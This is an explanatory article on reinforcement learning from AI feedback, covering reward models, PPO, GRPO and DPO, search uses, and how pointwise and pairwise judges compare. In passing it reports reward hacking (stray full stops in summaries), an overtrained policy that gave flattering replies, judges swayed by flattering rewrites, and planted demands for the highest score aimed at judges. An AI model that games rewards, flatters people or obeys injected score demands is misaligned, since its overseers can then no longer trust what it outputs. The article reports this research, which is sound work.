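# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback for text generation, and its use in search

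## How AI feedback training works and which search tasks it serves

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on another language model's judgements. It descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark the better answer in each pair and their choices become data for further training. RLAIF replaces the people with a model, mainly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a label from a model cost less than a tenth as much as one from a person.

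Developers first used reinforcement learning from AI feedback to make chatbots less harmful. They now also use it to train models that write summaries, add words to search queries and documents, and generate synthetic queries for training retrieval models. In each case, whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much better the model performs than the same model without that training.

### One post, two summaries

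Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest in a family of Google language models, to summarize long posts from the discussion site Reddit. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives every possible action a probability. Here the actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model writes one after another.

The policy writes two summaries of the post, which differ because it samples tokens at random from its own probabilities. Lee and colleagues instead used existing pairs of summaries from an OpenAI dataset and replaced the human labels with a model's. A second model, the *judge model*, then receives a prompt with instructions, the post, both summaries, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". Like any language model, the judge gives each possible next token a probability. The software takes the probabilities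 of "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one, for example 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other, so the judge doesn't have to write out a verdict. Since the order of the summaries can affect the result, Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

A verdict on two summaries has no use for a third one, and the later training needs a number for any summary the policy may come up with. So the next step is to train a *reward model*, which takes an input $x$ and a text $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between such numbers and the judge's preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a statistics paper of 1952:

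$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that text $y_w$ wins against text $y_l$. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities come close to the judge's. For the 0.6 in the example, the lead that fits exactly is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, only such differences have a meaning. Add 100 to the reward of every summary of the post and all the predicted preferences stay the same, so a reward of 2.3 taken alone says nothing about quality. (Lee and colleagues also tested a variant, direct RLAIF, in which the judge model scores each new text itself and the reward model drops out.)

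Now the policy writes fresh summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over texts that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates quality and was trained on a limited set of texts. Without the penalty, the policy tends to produce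 odd texts that the reward model scores too highly, which is called *reward hacking*. Even with the penalty, Lee and colleagues found superfluous full stops and spaces at the end of many summaries. They suspected reward hacking and removed these characters before showing the summaries to human raters.

The best possible solution of this objective has a closed form, and it shows rather well what the training does to a model:

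$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference can write just two summaries of the post, each half of the time, and one has a reward 0.4 higher. With $\beta = 0.4$ the better summary's share rises from 50% to 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 98%. The training shifts probability among texts that the old model could already write, and a text with zero probability before has zero probability afterwards. For a model that writes well on some attempts and badly on others there is a lot to win this way, and for one whose attempts all look alike there is very little.

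### REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and DPO

The closed form is out of reach in practice, since nobody can list every possible text. Several algorithms approach it by other means.

Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The reward arrives only when the summary is complete, so all its tokens share one reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from this reward, which is the reward that a second network (the value model, or critic) predicts from the text so far. The difference is the *advantage*. The update makes a token more probable in that context if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF, also limits the size of each step because, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, the plain objective would lead to excessively large updates. PPO removes any incentive to push the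 ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, typically 10% or 20% either side of 1. With a 20% band, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 would not improve the objective any further in that round. PPO has to hold four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward model and value model), which together can be nearly four times the size of the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025).

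Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model, which is usually as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The policy writes a group of texts for each input, and each text's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 7, 5, 5 and 3 become advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The judge may well have scored each text alone; the texts are compared only when the advantages are calculated. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per input than the older algorithms. In the theorem-proving experiments of *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), when every attempt in a group succeeded or every attempt failed, all the advantages were zero and only the KL term affected the policy. A judge that gives every summary an 8 would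 have the same effect. Nearly equal scores can make the policy learn from noise, because 8.01 and 7.99 become advantages of +1 and −1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes straight from the judge's pairs to the policy. Solve the closed form above for the reward and you get $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both texts of a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

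$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Minimizing the DPO loss makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. There is no reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that, with almost no tuning, the method performs similarly to PPO or better. Strictly speaking, this is not reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues count any use of AI labels to optimize a policy directly as RLAIF, as does most of the literature. Srivastava and Aggarwal see noisy labels as the method's weak point, because the ratios in the loss have no upper limit and a single wrongly labelled pair can push the policy far in the wrong direction.

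### Where the method came from

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced RLAIF in a mixed form, with AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The researchers wanted a chatbot that was harmless without being evasive, and they wrote 16 short principles to define harmlessness. For each of 182,831 prompts, most of them attempts to draw out something harmful, the policy wrote two responses. A judge model then chose between them under a randomly drawn principle, one of which asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. For helpfulness, the researchers used 135,296 comparisons made by people, and they trained one reward model on both sets. Using the judge's probabilities as training targets worked much better than using yes-or-no labels. When overtrained, the policy began to tell users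 that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

### What a search system needs written

A person who searches for "heart attack treatment" may miss the best article because it uses only the term "myocardial infarction". Researchers call this *vocabulary mismatch*, and it is why generated text is useful in search.

The mismatch hurts most in systems that match words. The standard one is BM25, which gives a document $d$ the following score for a query $q$:

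$$\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/L\big)}$$

The sum runs over the query's words. $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is large for words that few documents contain, $f(t,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average document length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Each repetition of a query word in the document raises the score by less than the one before. A query word that is missing from the document adds zero, even if the document contains a synonym.

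*Dense retrieval* tries to avoid this. An encoder, itself a small language model, turns the query and every document into vectors, and the system returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. The encoder has to learn what "close" should mean, and it learns from pairs of a query and a relevant passage $d^+$, set against other passages $d^-$. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models*, give the usual loss:

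$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

The loss falls when the similarity to the relevant passage rises above the similarity to the rest, and $\tau$ controls how sharply it falls. Many systems then add a *reranker*, a slower and more accurate model that processes the query together with each of the top hundred or so documents to improve their order. A reranker can't add documents that the earlier search missed.

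A language model can generate text for search in three ways. In *query expansion*, it writes extra words or a whole imagined answer, and the system searches with both the query and the addition. For a query about heart attacks, the addition might include "myocardial infarction". The user waits while the model writes, so every generated token adds delay. In *document expansion*, the model writes queries that a document could answer, and the system stores them with the document in its index. This happens once per document and doesn't noticeably delay the user's search. A *synthetic training query* is also generated from a document, but engineers use the pair to train a dense retriever or reranker, then discard the query instead of indexing it.

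Good writing means something different in these tasks than it does in a summary. An imagined answer with a wrong date can still contain the right vocabulary, though Li and colleagues warn that made-up content can also pull a search off topic. A synthetic query such as "What are the symptoms of this disease?" is fluent and fits its document, but it also fits many others. Some of those documents would then be among the $d^-$ in the loss above, and the encoder would learn to push away passages that answer the query. Much of a text's value here therefore depends on its *distinctiveness*, which is how well it picks out its own document from similar ones. A judge that sees only one query and one document has little information for assessing this.

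### Measuring a ranking

Almost every retrieval study uses the same two measures. Both depend on labels, usually from people, that mark which documents are relevant to a query.

*Reciprocal rank* is one divided by the position of the first relevant document. *nDCG@10*, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, takes in the whole top ten. A relevant document at position $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place, 0.5 in third and 0.39 in fifth. The sum, divided by the sum for a perfect ordering, gives a number from 0 to 1. (Where the labels have grades, a highly relevant document earns more than a marginal one.)

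Suppose two documents in the collection are relevant to a query, and the search puts them in positions 2 and 5. The sum is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. A perfect ordering would put them in positions 1 and 2, giving a sum of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. So nDCG@10 is 1.02/1.63, or 0.62, and the reciprocal rank is 0.5. The table adds two ways an expansion could improve the ranking.

| Positions of the two relevant documents | nDCG@10 | Reciprocal rank |
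|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Moving the lower document up two places doesn't change the reciprocal rank, but moving the upper one up one place doubles it. Studies average these scores over all test queries, and many report nDCG@10 multiplied by 100. A document without a label normally counts as irrelevant, so a method gets no credit for finding good passages that no assessor looked at.

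### Whose feedback?

The word "feedback" refers to different things in the search literature. Suppose the policy has written an expansion for the query "heart attack treatment" and training requires a score for it. A developer can ask a language model how useful the expansion looks. This is RLAIF in the strict sense, the same method used for the Reddit summaries.

The developer can also run the expanded query through a retriever or reranker and use its score for a document that should come up. A trained model produces this score, so it can loosely be called "AI feedback", and Srivastava and Aggarwal use the term broadly enough to include specialized classifiers for toxicity, bias or factual errors. But the score measures how the text affects one particular search system, not a model's opinion of the text.

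The developer can instead run the search and check where a passage that people have marked as relevant ranks in the results. This metric is computed from human labels, so it is not AI feedback. Using it as a reward is closer to what Liu and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where an outside check, such as running code, determines the score.

Preference training based on search rankings is easy to confuse with training on AI feedback because the training step can be identical. Aligned Query Expansion (AQE), one of the systems that Li and colleagues review, has a model write a pool of expansions for each query, ranks them by how high the labelled passage appears in the search results, and pairs expansions from the top and bottom of the pool. It then applies the DPO loss, exactly as one would to pairs from a judge model. ExpandR, another of these systems,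 uses both the rank of the labelled passage and whether the expansion agrees with the answer the language model itself gives after reading that passage. A gain from AQE is evidence that preference training can improve expansions, but it is almost no evidence about whether a language model's opinion would have been a good enough training signal.

The sources of feedback also have different kinds of error. Srivastava and Aggarwal model a human score as the true value plus random noise, and an AI score as the true value plus a bias that depends on the text, such as a bias toward length or confidence. Noise averages out over many labels, but bias doesn't, so the policy learns it. This description somewhat understates human error, because people have consistent biases too. Lee and colleagues, for example, had to correct their human ratings for length. AI bias is still a concern, especially in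 search, where a judge model's bias toward smooth, complete prose may have little to do with finding documents. A rank computed from human labels avoids that bias, but it ties the policy to one retriever and to the passages that people happened to label. It also requires the human labels that RLAIF was supposed to make unnecessary. A company with millions of unlabelled internal documents can only use a judge model or a retriever's score unless it pays for labelling.

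### Gain over which baseline?

*Unaligned generation* means text from the same model before any feedback training. This baseline may be a raw model, which has learned only to continue text; an instruction-tuned model, which has also learned from examples to follow requests; or a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a task, which has learned to imitate good outputs for that task. The more of this training the baseline has had, the less feedback training can add.

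Lee and colleagues use "SFT" for two different baselines. For summarization, it is PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and for dialogue, it is a general instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS with no further training on the task. Bai and colleagues started their AI-feedback training from a model they had already fine-tuned on self-corrected, less harmful answers, while the human-feedback models in the same charts started from a raw model. The difference between the final results therefore reflects more than the source of the labels. Many chat models now available for download have already been through preference training before anyone applies RLAIF to them, so it is wrong to call those baselines "unaligned".

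In search, comparing a feedback-trained model only with the original query can overstate the benefit of the training. For example, a query alone might reach an nDCG@10 of 0.40, with an expansion from an ordinary prompted model raising it to 0.46 and one from a feedback-trained model raising it to 0.48. A paper could truthfully report a gain of 0.08 over the original query, but 0.06 of that came from having an expansion at all and only 0.02 from the training. A stricter comparison lets the model without feedback training write several expansions and keeps the one scored highest by the judge or reward model used in training, a technique known as best-of-N sampling. If that also reached 0.48, the feedback training would have made the system faster without improving its results.

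## How pointwise scores are computed and how they compare with pairwise judgements

Best-of-N sampling and GRPO both need a number for every text the policy writes. In *pointwise scoring*, the judge model gives this number directly by rating each text on its own. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two texts for the same input, and a further step converts these choices into numbers. Developers use both formats as rewards, and each has its own typical mistakes, which the policy can learn.

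### A score from 1 to 10

Direct RLAIF, the variant without a reward model, uses pointwise scores. For summaries, Lee and colleagues gave the judge a Reddit post, one summary and a request for a score from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect"). The software then looked up how likely the judge was to answer with each of the ten numbers, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and took the average score they imply:

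$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

A last step maps $s$ to the range from −1 to 1. With a linear mapping, the obvious choice, the reward is $(s-5.5)/4.5$.

Suppose the judge assigns a summary probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the scores 6, 7 and 8. The average is 7.1 and the reward is about 0.36. If another summary of the same post has the probabilities for 6 and 8 swapped, its average is 6.9 and its reward is about 0.31. Using only the most likely score would give both summaries a 7.

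Training can turn a gap of 0.2 points between two summaries into a large difference in how often the policy writes each one. Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.05. If the reference model writes the two summaries equally often, the optimal policy then writes the better one about 70% of the time. If the reward were the most likely digit, which is the same for both summaries, that share would stay at 50%.

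Rescaling the probabilities also matters, because a judge may put some probability on words that aren't scores. If 5% goes there and the software skips the rescaling, the 7.1 drops to about 6.7 for a reason unrelated to the summary. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, criticize an earlier method, G-Eval, for this. They also ask the judge for a score on a finer scale, for example out of 100, and convert the average back to a five-point scale, because coarse scales hide small differences. Averaging still loses some information, since a judge that is certain of a 7 produces the same 7.0 as one that puts half its probability on 4 and half on 10.

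Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model because its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. A reward model usually learns from texts that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's new texts look less and less like those examples. An off-the-shelf judge avoids this problem, but an update to the judge could shift every score, and Lee and colleagues warn that the public versions of their PaLM 2 models may change. A uniform shift does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it does matter if a developer uses a fixed threshold, such as keeping every synthetic query that scores at least 8.

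### Rubrics and reward models

A rating from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what quality means. A *rubric* spells it out as a list of written criteria, and the judge marks each one separately. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, start from the usual formula, in which criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$ and earns a mark $a_k$ of 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

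A few criteria allow only a few possible scores, so ties are common. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace each mark with a margin, the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". The table shows an invented example with two summaries of one post.

| Criterion | Weight | Margin, summary A | Margin, summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the author's question | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
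| Includes the main facts | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Leaves out side issues | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Score from yes-or-no marks | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score from margins | | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The margins clearly helped on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, but on IFBench, a similar test, they did about as well as tossing a coin for each tie. On InfoBench, yes-or-no marks tied 140 of 488 pairs. The margins picked the right response in 98 of those ties and kept 305 of the 312 verdicts that were already right. On IFBench, they picked the right response in 68 of 115 ties, while random numbers in their place got 67 right. The margins also spoiled 21 correct verdicts on IFBench and corrected 13 wrong ones.

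A rubric with poorly chosen criteria can also favor the worse response. Jiang and colleagues describe a question about the difference between birding and bird watching. One rubric generator produced criteria such as conciseness, clear organization and a neutral tone, and an inaccurate answer scored higher than an accurate one, even though the judge had separately flagged the error. Their own generator focused on whether the response answered the question correctly, and the accurate answer won.

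To get such rubrics, they alternately trained two copies of Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. One copy writes the rubric and the other scores responses against it. The scoring model gets a reward when its score for the preferred response in a labelled pair exceeds its average score for the other response. The rubric writer gets a reward when its rubric leads the scoring model to rank the pair correctly, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. The system is trained on preference pairs but afterwards scores each text on its own.

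The reward model in ordinary RLAIF also learns from pairs but scores one text at a time. It may be less accurate than the judge it learns from. In the summarization work of Lee and colleagues, the judge's verdicts agreed with human preferences in 78.0% of pairs, and the reward model trained on those verdicts agreed in 74.2%. However, the test sets differed, and the judge's included only pairs on which the human raters had been confident. A reward model trained on human labels reached 79.3%.

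### Two meanings of "pointwise"

In search research, "pointwise" can also describe how many inputs a reward depends on. An input is a prompt or document, and an output is a text that the policy writes for it. *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback* (Ai, Dou and Zhang, 2025), a chapter on search with generative models, classifies feedback methods in both senses. The table below applies its distinction to a policy that writes search queries for documents.

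| | One output at a time | Several outputs together |
|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | A judge rates one query from 1 to 10 | A judge picks the better of two queries for the same document |
| Several documents together | A retriever tests whether one query ranks its own document above similar ones | The reward compares queries for a whole group of similar documents |

A pairwise comparison of two queries for one document is pointwise with respect to inputs, because it involves only one document. Ai and colleagues put both RLHF and RLAIF in this class. They contrast these with reinforcement learning from contrastive feedback, which uses a *group-wise reward*. The system generates texts for several similar documents, then uses a retrieval model's results to score how well each text fits its own document. Ai and colleagues call this method groupwise for outputs as well, but each text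 gets its own score, so the method could also be classed as groupwise for inputs and pointwise for outputs.

A medical collection might contain 30 documents about aspirin after a heart attack. For one of them, the policy generates the queries "Should patients take aspirin after a heart attack?" and "What daily dose of aspirin follows a heart attack?" A judge given both queries may well choose the one about the dose, especially if its prompt calls for specific queries. But the judge has no information about whether the other 29 documents also give a dose, and neither a second query for the same document nor a finer scoring scale provides it.

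Summaries have the same problem. Ai and colleagues give the example of Flan-T5, an older language model that tends to produce identical summaries for similar documents. Each summary may be accurate, but a person looking at the search results can't tell the documents apart. The tests in the rest of this section compare judging outputs one at a time with judging several together. The outputs judged together are always for the same input, so the tests are much more relevant to general writing quality than to distinctiveness.

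### Agreement with labelled preferences

The 78.0% agreement in the summarization work of Lee and colleagues came from pairwise comparison by PaLM 2 L, the largest model in the family. This is about as high as one could hope for, since earlier researchers estimated that human raters of the same data agree with each other 73–77% of the time. The smaller PaLM 2 S and PaLM 2 XS reached 73.8% and 62.7%. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict usually raised agreement slightly. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help, and with eight of them agreement fell from 77.4% to 69.8%.

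Jiang and colleagues used rubrics on ten sets of preference tests to check whether models judge better by comparing two responses or by scoring each separately. When GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the criteria and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite applied them, comparisons identified the preferred response in 71.3% of cases on average, and separate scores did so in only 42.1%. Guessing between two responses would give 50%, so the low figure is probably due more to ties being counted as failures than to bad judgement. With Qwen-3-8B in both roles, the gap almost disappeared, at 58.9% for comparisons and 57.3% for separate scores. After Jiang and colleagues trained it, the same small model reached 73.1% with separate scores, slightly above the 71.3% that the two commercial models reached when prompted to compare responses.

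For small judges without such training, both formats can do worse than guessing. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on RewardBench2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses and guessing gives 25%. Pointwise ratings averaged 17.3%, pairwise comparisons 19.7% and rankings of all four responses 21.0%. Results varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B scored 32.2% with ratings and 24.8% with comparisons, while OLMo2-7B scored 8.9% and 24.8%. A developer with a small judge should therefore test both formats on that judge rather than rely on the average.

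They also tried another pointwise score, called FLIP, in which a model reads only the response and guesses the instruction that produced it instead of rating it. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, measured by F1, which combines the share of the guess's words that appear in the instruction with the share of the instruction's words that appear in the guess. An off-topic response leads to a wrong guess and a low score. FLIP averaged 34.5% with the same 13 models. It did best on the subset that tests whether a response stays on topic (59.6%) and was slightly below chance on precise instruction following (23.3%). A policy could raise this reward by repeating the instruction. But when the researchers planted paraphrased instructions in bad responses, FLIP still did better than the ordinary judges did under attacks aimed at them, such as a planted demand for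 the highest score.

### Position, length and tone

The order of the texts can bias pairwise judgements but not pointwise scores. Lee and colleagues ran comparisons in both orders and found that PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, PaLM 2 S in 21% and PaLM 2 XS in 56%. In these cases, the largest model (L) nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second. Averaging the two runs removes this bias, but it also removes much of the information in the label. If a judge always picks the second summary, the average is close to 50:50 whatever the summaries contain.

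This may partly explain why direct scoring by PaLM 2 XS worked better than a reward model trained on the same small judge's comparisons. Human raters preferred the policy trained on direct scores in 60% of cases. Lee and colleagues themselves attribute the result to the reward model losing information and becoming increasingly stale.

The best evidence on other irrelevant features comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions, and recorded which answer each of four open models favoured. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly, but only about 9% of the time when it scored each answer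 alone. Judges with 70 and 72 billion parameters were hardly better than those with 3 billion.

A judge can have a low rate of reversals because it is insensitive, in which case it would also miss real improvements. A second experiment used pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in tone. Separate scores tied in 85–93% of cases, while pairwise comparisons tied in only 2–7%. A tie was the correct verdict for these pairs, but GRPO would get no signal from ties between texts that differ in quality.

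A third experiment partly addresses this objection. One response followed three formatting instructions, and another broke one, two or all three of them but sounded more assertive. The judge still identified the correct response when it scored the two separately, but it was much less accurate when it compared them, especially if the assertive response broke only one or two instructions. This is strong evidence for pointwise scoring where a judge can check the criterion within a single text. It is weaker evidence for a criterion such as "the more useful summary", which has no rule to check against.

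Length bias can also carry over from the judge to the policy. Jiang and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using several rewards. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, the starting model scored 33.5, or 36.2 after a correction for length. Training with RM-R1, a judge that reasons before its verdict, raised the plain score to 53.2 but the corrected one only to 42.7. Training with their rubric scores gave 50.9 and 49.3, so the plain scores alone would have favoured RM-R1 even though the rubric scores did better after the correction.

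### Contradictions and cycles

A judge that gives one text a 7 and another a 6 often fails to prefer the first in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 10,800 pairs and found that its scores contradicted its comparisons in 23.3% of cases. That figure includes pairs with equal scores where one text won the comparison, which happens easily on a five-point scale. Averaging over the probabilities on a finer scale cut the rate to 14.9%, so more than a third of the contradictions came from how the software read the scores.

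Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, found even less consistency in eight existing judges, whose scores and comparisons agreed in only 46–61% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, despite its 671 billion parameters, reached only 53%. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge partly on a reward for giving matching verdicts in both formats. Its consistency rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so about a third of its verdicts still conflicted. Its agreement with human labels, which consistency doesn't guarantee, also rose on one test set, from 69.6% to 76.8%. Training for consistency accounted for about two points of that gain, and earlier training stages for the rest.

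Comparisons can also contradict each other, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had recent models compare four responses in all possible pairs and found such cycles in 5–9% of cases, for example 5.0% with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Pointwise scores can't form a cycle because numbers always have an order, though that order may be wrong.

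A lower cycle rate also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues varied the prompt for one judge, the version with the fewest cycles (2.3%) was also the least accurate, at 76.8%. The most accurate version, at 85.7%, produced cycles in 6.7% of cases. Cautious prompts lead to more ties, and a tie can't be part of a cycle under their definition.

### What each format costs

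Pointwise scoring of $n$ texts takes $n$ calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, and twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A typical GRPO group of 8 texts needs 8 calls for pointwise scoring and 56 for pairwise comparison in both orders, and a group of 16 needs 16 and 240. For a million documents with eight candidate queries each, the totals are 8 million and 56 million calls.

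Ordinary RLAIF avoids most of this computation because the judge labels a fixed set of pairs once and a small reward model does the scoring afterwards. Direct scoring can require more judge calls than labelling pairs. The summarization data of Lee and colleagues included about 92,000 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes about 184,000 calls. Their reinforcement learning made eight passes over some 117,000 posts, so directly scoring one summary per post in each pass would take more than 900,000 calls. They used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge for direct RLAIF to reduce computation.

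A judge can also score the whole group of responses in one call. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that receives a written principle, the prompt and all the candidate responses. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. They did this partly to save computation, since pairwise ranking requires a lot of it when the judge reasons before each verdict. The drawback is that the order of two responses can depend on which others are in the group. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one of the three. The order of the two unchanged responses flipped in 7–17% of cases, depending on the judge and the replaced response's position in the prompt.

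### Scores and comparisons as training rewards

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't measure the quality of the policies trained with it. Ai and colleagues knew of no RLAIF study that had ranked whole groups of outputs, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues have since trained policies with ratings, rankings and comparisons under otherwise equal conditions. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge throughout. They repeated every run five times and had other language models evaluate the results.

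Their own method starts from all pairwise verdicts and removes those that cause cycles. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Counting wins alone gives A and B two each, and C and D one each. But if we drop the odd verdict for D over A, everything else fits the order A, B, C, D. The reward is then a text's remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which gives 2, 1, −1 and −2. (For larger groups, finding the smallest set of verdicts to drop is hard, and the researchers use a fast approximation.)

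| Reward for Qwen3-14B | Arena-Hard (0–100) | MT-Bench, first turn (0–10) | WritingBench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 | 7.31 | 7.95 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 48.4 | 7.93 | 8.12 |
| Ranking of the whole group | 49.4 | 7.33 | 8.24 |
| Share of comparisons won | 51.6 | 7.58 | 8.44 |
| Comparisons without cycles | 52.9 | 8.06 | 8.56 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, pointwise ratings brought no gain over the starting model, while plain comparisons added 2.5 points. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the 2.5-point gain is real, but the further 1.3 points from removing cycles are less certain. Comparisons also did better on WritingBench, but ratings beat plain comparisons on the first turn of MT-Bench. With Qwen3-8B as the policy and a related algorithm, comparisons again led on Arena-Hard, by 51.9 to 50.2, and ratings again led on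 MT-Bench, by 7.32 to 6.89.

The policy trained on comparisons won on WritingBench, even though that benchmark rates answers one by one. This suggests that a reward's resemblance to the benchmark doesn't fully explain the results on Arena-Hard, whose judge compares answers, and MT-Bench, whose judge rates them one by one. On balance, these results are the best evidence for pairwise rewards in general writing tasks. They apply to groups of answers from one policy, where the differences are often small.

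Wang, Brahman and colleagues instead found that ratings did better than comparisons and rankings in a best-of-N test under similar conditions. They drew 16 responses per prompt from one model and had small judges select the best. Comparisons and rankings sometimes made the results worse as the number of candidates grew. The size of the judge is a likely reason for the disagreement. Their judges had 1 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Liu, Zhang and colleagues used one with 32 billion, and small judges have particular trouble with the order of texts.

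How the judge produces a pointwise score seems to matter at least as much as the choice between pointwise and pairwise formats. In results that Jiang and colleagues collected for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model scored 77.3 on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions. DPO on pairs from a plain AI judge lowered this to 75.2, while pairs chosen with checklists raised it to 78.6 and the group's own rubric scores raised it to 80.7. With GRPO, the rubric scores raised an average over IFEval and AlpacaEval from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 for Skywork, a conventional reward model trained on pairs.

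Neither study compared the best version of one format with the best version of the other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with plain 1–10 ratings, not with trained rubric scores, and Jiang and colleagues didn't include a reward based on the share of comparisons won. The advantage of comparisons in the table above might therefore be smaller against a better pointwise judge.

A judge that does badly on a preference benchmark can still be useful in training. Wang, Brahman and colleagues used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model already trained with DPO, using 12,000 WildChat prompts and eight responses to each. Before GRPO, the model averaged 62.3 over five tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Training with pointwise ratings from Qwen3-1.7B raised the average to 63.5, although this judge had picked the best of four responses on RewardBench2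 only 24% of the time, no better than chance. FLIP with the same small model raised the average to 64.6. A weak judge may still help because a policy in training produces some plainly bad responses, which the judge can mark down, whereas RewardBench2 tests hard distinctions between plausible ones.

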